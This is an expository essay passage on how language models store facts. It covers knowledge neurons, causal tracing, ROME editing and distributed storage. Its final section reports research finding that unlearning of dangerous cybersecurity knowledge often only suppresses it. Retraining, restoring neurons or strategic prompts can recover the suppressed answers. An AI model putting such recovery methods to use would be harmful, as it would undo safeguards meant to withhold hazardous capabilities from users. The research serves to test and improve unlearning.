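Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They applied the same search to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these", and it found neurons, as it had for facts. But a neuron that favours "these" before a plural noun doesn't store a fact about the world. They concluded that the MLP weights store patterns of which words go together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

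The grammar result shows that the search isn't specific to facts. Whether a word pattern can also be knowledge depends on what else the model can do with it. A model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" but can't use Dublin in any other sentence has only the pattern, while a model that can also plan a trip to the Irish capital has more than the pattern, even if the same neurons are involved.

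Several groups of neurons may also each store the same fact. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) call these "degenerate" knowledge neurons, using a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. In their account, each group can also help store other facts. Removing one group then has little effect, so a researcher who removed only that group might wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do with the fact.

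### Tracing and editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) approached the question from the layers in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their causal tracing runs the model three times:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every vector along the way.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" at the start, and the model loses the answer.
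3. They keep the noise but restore one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how far "Seattle" recovers.

The noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of giving the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across about a thousand statements. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, around layer 15 of the model's 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLP layers accounted for most of the recovery at that token. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

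They then built an editing method on this, called ROME. It treats the output vectors of one MLP layer as a matrix W. The layer's activations at the end of the subject's name form a pattern k\*, and the edit changes W so that this pattern produces a new vector v\*:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C records which activation patterns are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs those as little as possible. Suppose that a layer has three neurons, that the Eiffel Tower gives the pattern (0.8, 0.6, 0), and that C is the identity matrix, so it has no effect. To change the tower's stored location to Rome, the edit adds 0.8 of the required change to the first neuron's output vector and 0.6 of it to the second's. The tower's pattern then produces 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, the full change. A subject with the pattern (0, 0, 1) is unaffected, but one with the pattern (1, 0,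 0) gets 80% of the tower's change.

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in every case when the question kept its original wording, and in 96% of cases when the wording changed. For similar subjects, it still gave the right answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. These results are much better than those from editing knowledge neurons. However, ROME changes a whole layer's response to a pattern over thousands of neurons, so its success is not evidence that any one neuron holds the fact. Niu and colleagues also found that edited models often failed when asked for the same fact in reverse. For example, a model taught that the capital of Ireland is Cork should also complete "Cork is the capital of" with "Ireland".

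Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) then tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether editing a fact works best in the layers where tracing locates it. It didn't, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. The choice of layer alone explained about 95% of the variation in how well edits worked. Adding the tracing result for the particular fact explained about a tenth of a percentage point more, or about three points more in the most favourable version of the task.

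An edit can change a model's answer without changing the layer that stores the fact, because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream. If layer 15 raises the score of "Paris" by 3, an edit to layer 5 that raises "Rome" by 4 changes the answer and leaves layer 15 as it was. A successful edit at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model stored the fact there, and the old fact may still be in the weights.

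### One fact, many neurons

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap measured how many neurons a researcher must change before a model gets a fact wrong. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, the number was between 44 and 273, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese report on their work. In a model with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B, 273 is about 0.06% of the total. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as they removed more neurons.

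These counts are compatible with the four neurons found by Dai and colleagues, who used a much smaller model and counted neurons that consistently affected the probability. Shone and Dunlap counted how many neurons it took to change the answer.

One of the facts was that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons involved in recalling it, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. They describe recall as running through several paths at once, and say that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. Some invented scores illustrate how this could lead the model to answer Borges.

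| What the neurons contribute | García Márquez | Borges | Cervantes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers in Spanish | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Latin American writers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The link from this novel | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| How often the name comes up in general | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4.5 | 3 |

Without the third row, the totals are 4, 4.5 and 3, and the model answers "Borges". The wrong answer is a sensible one because most of the model's information about the author remains. Shone and Dunlap suggest that some of language models' confident false answers arise in this way, when one piece of knowledge is missing and the model fills in something that fits the rest.

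"Related" is a loose standard, though. A neuron for Latin American writers is related to thousands of facts, and a question about a novel will activate many neurons whose descriptions involve literature, whether or not they help with the answer. It would be useful to know how many neurons that are active on the question but don't affect the answer also have related descriptions.

Single neurons can still have large effects. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a project of about 20 hours on the model Gemma 2 2B, found that the most influential neurons often kept the same role across prompts, such as tracking an entity (a particular person or place, for example). Researchers at Google tested 200 entities and report that for many of them, a single MLP neuron can trigger a kind of amnesia about the entity. But a neuron that the model needs in order to recognize an entity would affect every fact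 about it at once, so it more plausibly represents a concept, like the neurons for Texas, than stores any one fact.

### More facts than neurons

If every fact needed its own neuron, Llama 3.1 8B could hold at most 458,752 facts. A large model surely holds more, and superposition in its MLP layers is one possible explanation. Neurons can also store facts jointly in a simpler way. Suppose a model has to store nine capitals.

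| | Starts with A | Starts with B | Starts with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Austria: Vienna | Belgium: Brussels | Croatia: Zagreb |
| Africa | Angola: Luanda | Botswana: Gaborone | Chad: N'Djamena |
| Asia | Afghanistan: Kabul | Bangladesh: Dhaka | Cambodia: Phnom Penh |

Six neurons are enough, one for each row and one for each column. Each neuron adds 1 to the score of all three capitals in its row or column. Botswana activates the "Africa" neuron and the "starts with B" neuron, so Gaborone gets 2, four other capitals get 1, and the remaining four get 0. Every neuron has one clear meaning, but none is specific to Botswana. Hinton and colleagues' 1986 word network used much the same scheme.

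The advantage grows quickly with the number of properties. With three properties of ten values each, 30 neurons can distinguish 1,000 subjects. The right answer then scores 3 and the closest wrong answers score 2, so the margin is proportionally smaller and noise is more likely to cause an error.

The facts still take up room in the weights. Each of those 30 neurons needs an output vector that supports a hundred different answers. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for building an MLP that stores a list of facts without training. The MLP needs on the order of F log F parameters to store F facts, which is the best possible rate. The logarithm appears because picking one answer out of F takes log₂ F bits. A million facts, each with a million possible answers, therefore take about 20 million bits.

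In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 12,288 weights. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimated that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, the weights of about 800 neurons could hold the million facts. That rate is an upper limit, and real models also use their weights for grammar and everything else. Still, we can infer very little about how many facts a model can hold from its number of neurons.

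Linsefors doesn't expect superposition among MLP neurons, and answers this objection by arguing that language models can store more facts than they have neurons without superposition. Linsefors adds that superposition isn't a very useful concept in practice. The six neurons for capitals don't store extra features along nearly perpendicular directions, at least if the features are the three continents and the three letters.

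Someone could reply that the countries are features too. Botswana is the pattern in which "Africa" and "starts with B" are active, and there are nine such patterns in a space of six dimensions. Angola and Botswana share a neuron, so their patterns are 60 degrees apart rather than at a right angle. Whether to call this superposition depends on whether "Botswana" counts as a feature or only as a combination of features, a choice that doesn't change the arithmetic. The same question arose about dictionaries in Bushnaq's elephant example.

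Sharing neurons causes the superposition catastrophe again, because Austria and Botswana together activate the same four neurons as Angola and Belgium, which makes the two pairs indistinguishable. This is less of a problem in a transformer than in Bowers and colleagues' networks, because a transformer's MLP layers process one token at a time. But a single token's vector can still carry information about several subjects.

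A network also has less freedom with facts than with categories. Cammarata's small image networks could merge many kinds of car, but a language model that merged all African countries into one neuron, and kept no other information about them, could not name any of their capitals. It has to keep the distinctions somewhere, and combining a few broad neurons is an efficient way to do so.

### Forgetting and hiding

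Trying to delete knowledge from a model is a practical test of whether anyone can find it. Unlearning is extra training meant to make a model forget something, such as private data or dangerous skills. Shone and Dunlap examined published models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

The usual test for unlearned models has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and some of the models scored close to 25%, the rate for guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer. As 新智元 reports, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. Part of this could come from wording, because a right answer may read better than the wrong ones, and unlearning would not remove that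 clue. Wording is less likely to explain what Shone and Dunlap saw inside the models. After some unlearning methods, text about the forbidden subject disrupted the model's computation, much like a hidden trigger. After others, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end.

In a few of the models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state was enough to return some suppressed answers to first place. Those neurons had probably been blocking the answers, while the knowledge was stored elsewhere all along. An experiment that restores a behaviour can therefore locate what was blocking it rather than where the knowledge is stored.

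Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a similar gap in models' answers. Models that passed standard tests of forgetting did less well when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had been made to forget, then tested them on other forgotten facts that nobody could work out from the first group. According to their abstract, this recovered 88% of the original accuracy. Since the retraining didn't include the tested facts, most of the information must still have been in the weights. Hinton and colleagues had earlier seen words come back in the same way after they damaged their network and retrained it on other words.

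*bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a capability is never a separate module. It is spread over the weights in whatever way was useful, so removing it would mean rebuilding the structure that supports it. That seems right for a broad skill like hacking, which draws on knowledge of programming that nobody wants to delete, but it is too strong for single facts. In the table of capitals, removing the "Africa" neuron damages three facts, and the model might answer "Brussels" for Botswana. But lowering that neuron's support for Gaborone from 1 to 0 removes only the answer for Botswana and leaves the other eight capitals intact.

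Doing this in a real model requires knowing which part of which weights to change. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) attempts it for concepts such as Harry Potter by separating a model's parameters into components, editing the ones that encode the concept and recombining them all. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies older unlearning methods in a two-layer network small enough for people to read its weights. The network learns a logical formula whose clauses are encoded by "positive" neurons, while "negative" neurons suppress false positives. Reading the weights shows whether a clause has been removed from the positive neurons or is still there but suppressed by stronger negative neurons.

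### What a location would be

Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. For most of the facts they tested, there is no single neuron that holds the fact and could be removed to delete it. Each neuron has a readable meaning, but the fact is in how the neurons' outputs overlap. For example, someone who knew only the labels "Africa" and "starts with B" couldn't tell that the model stores the capital of Botswana. They would have to look at both output vectors and notice that Gaborone is the only capital that both support.

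Someone who has read a fact in this sense should be able to predict what else will break when neurons are removed. A person who understood the table would predict that removing the "Africa" neuron harms the answers for Angola and Chad but not Croatia. For García Márquez, they should be able to say beforehand which neurons' removal would make the network answer Borges, which would make it answer Cervantes, and for which other novels it would no longer name the right author.

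A fact can also be separate from others without having its own neurons. The model's knowledge of Botswana's capital depends on two neurons that it shares with facts about four other countries, yet one small change to the weights removes only the fact about Botswana. Shared storage therefore doesn't by itself rule out the separate beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind.
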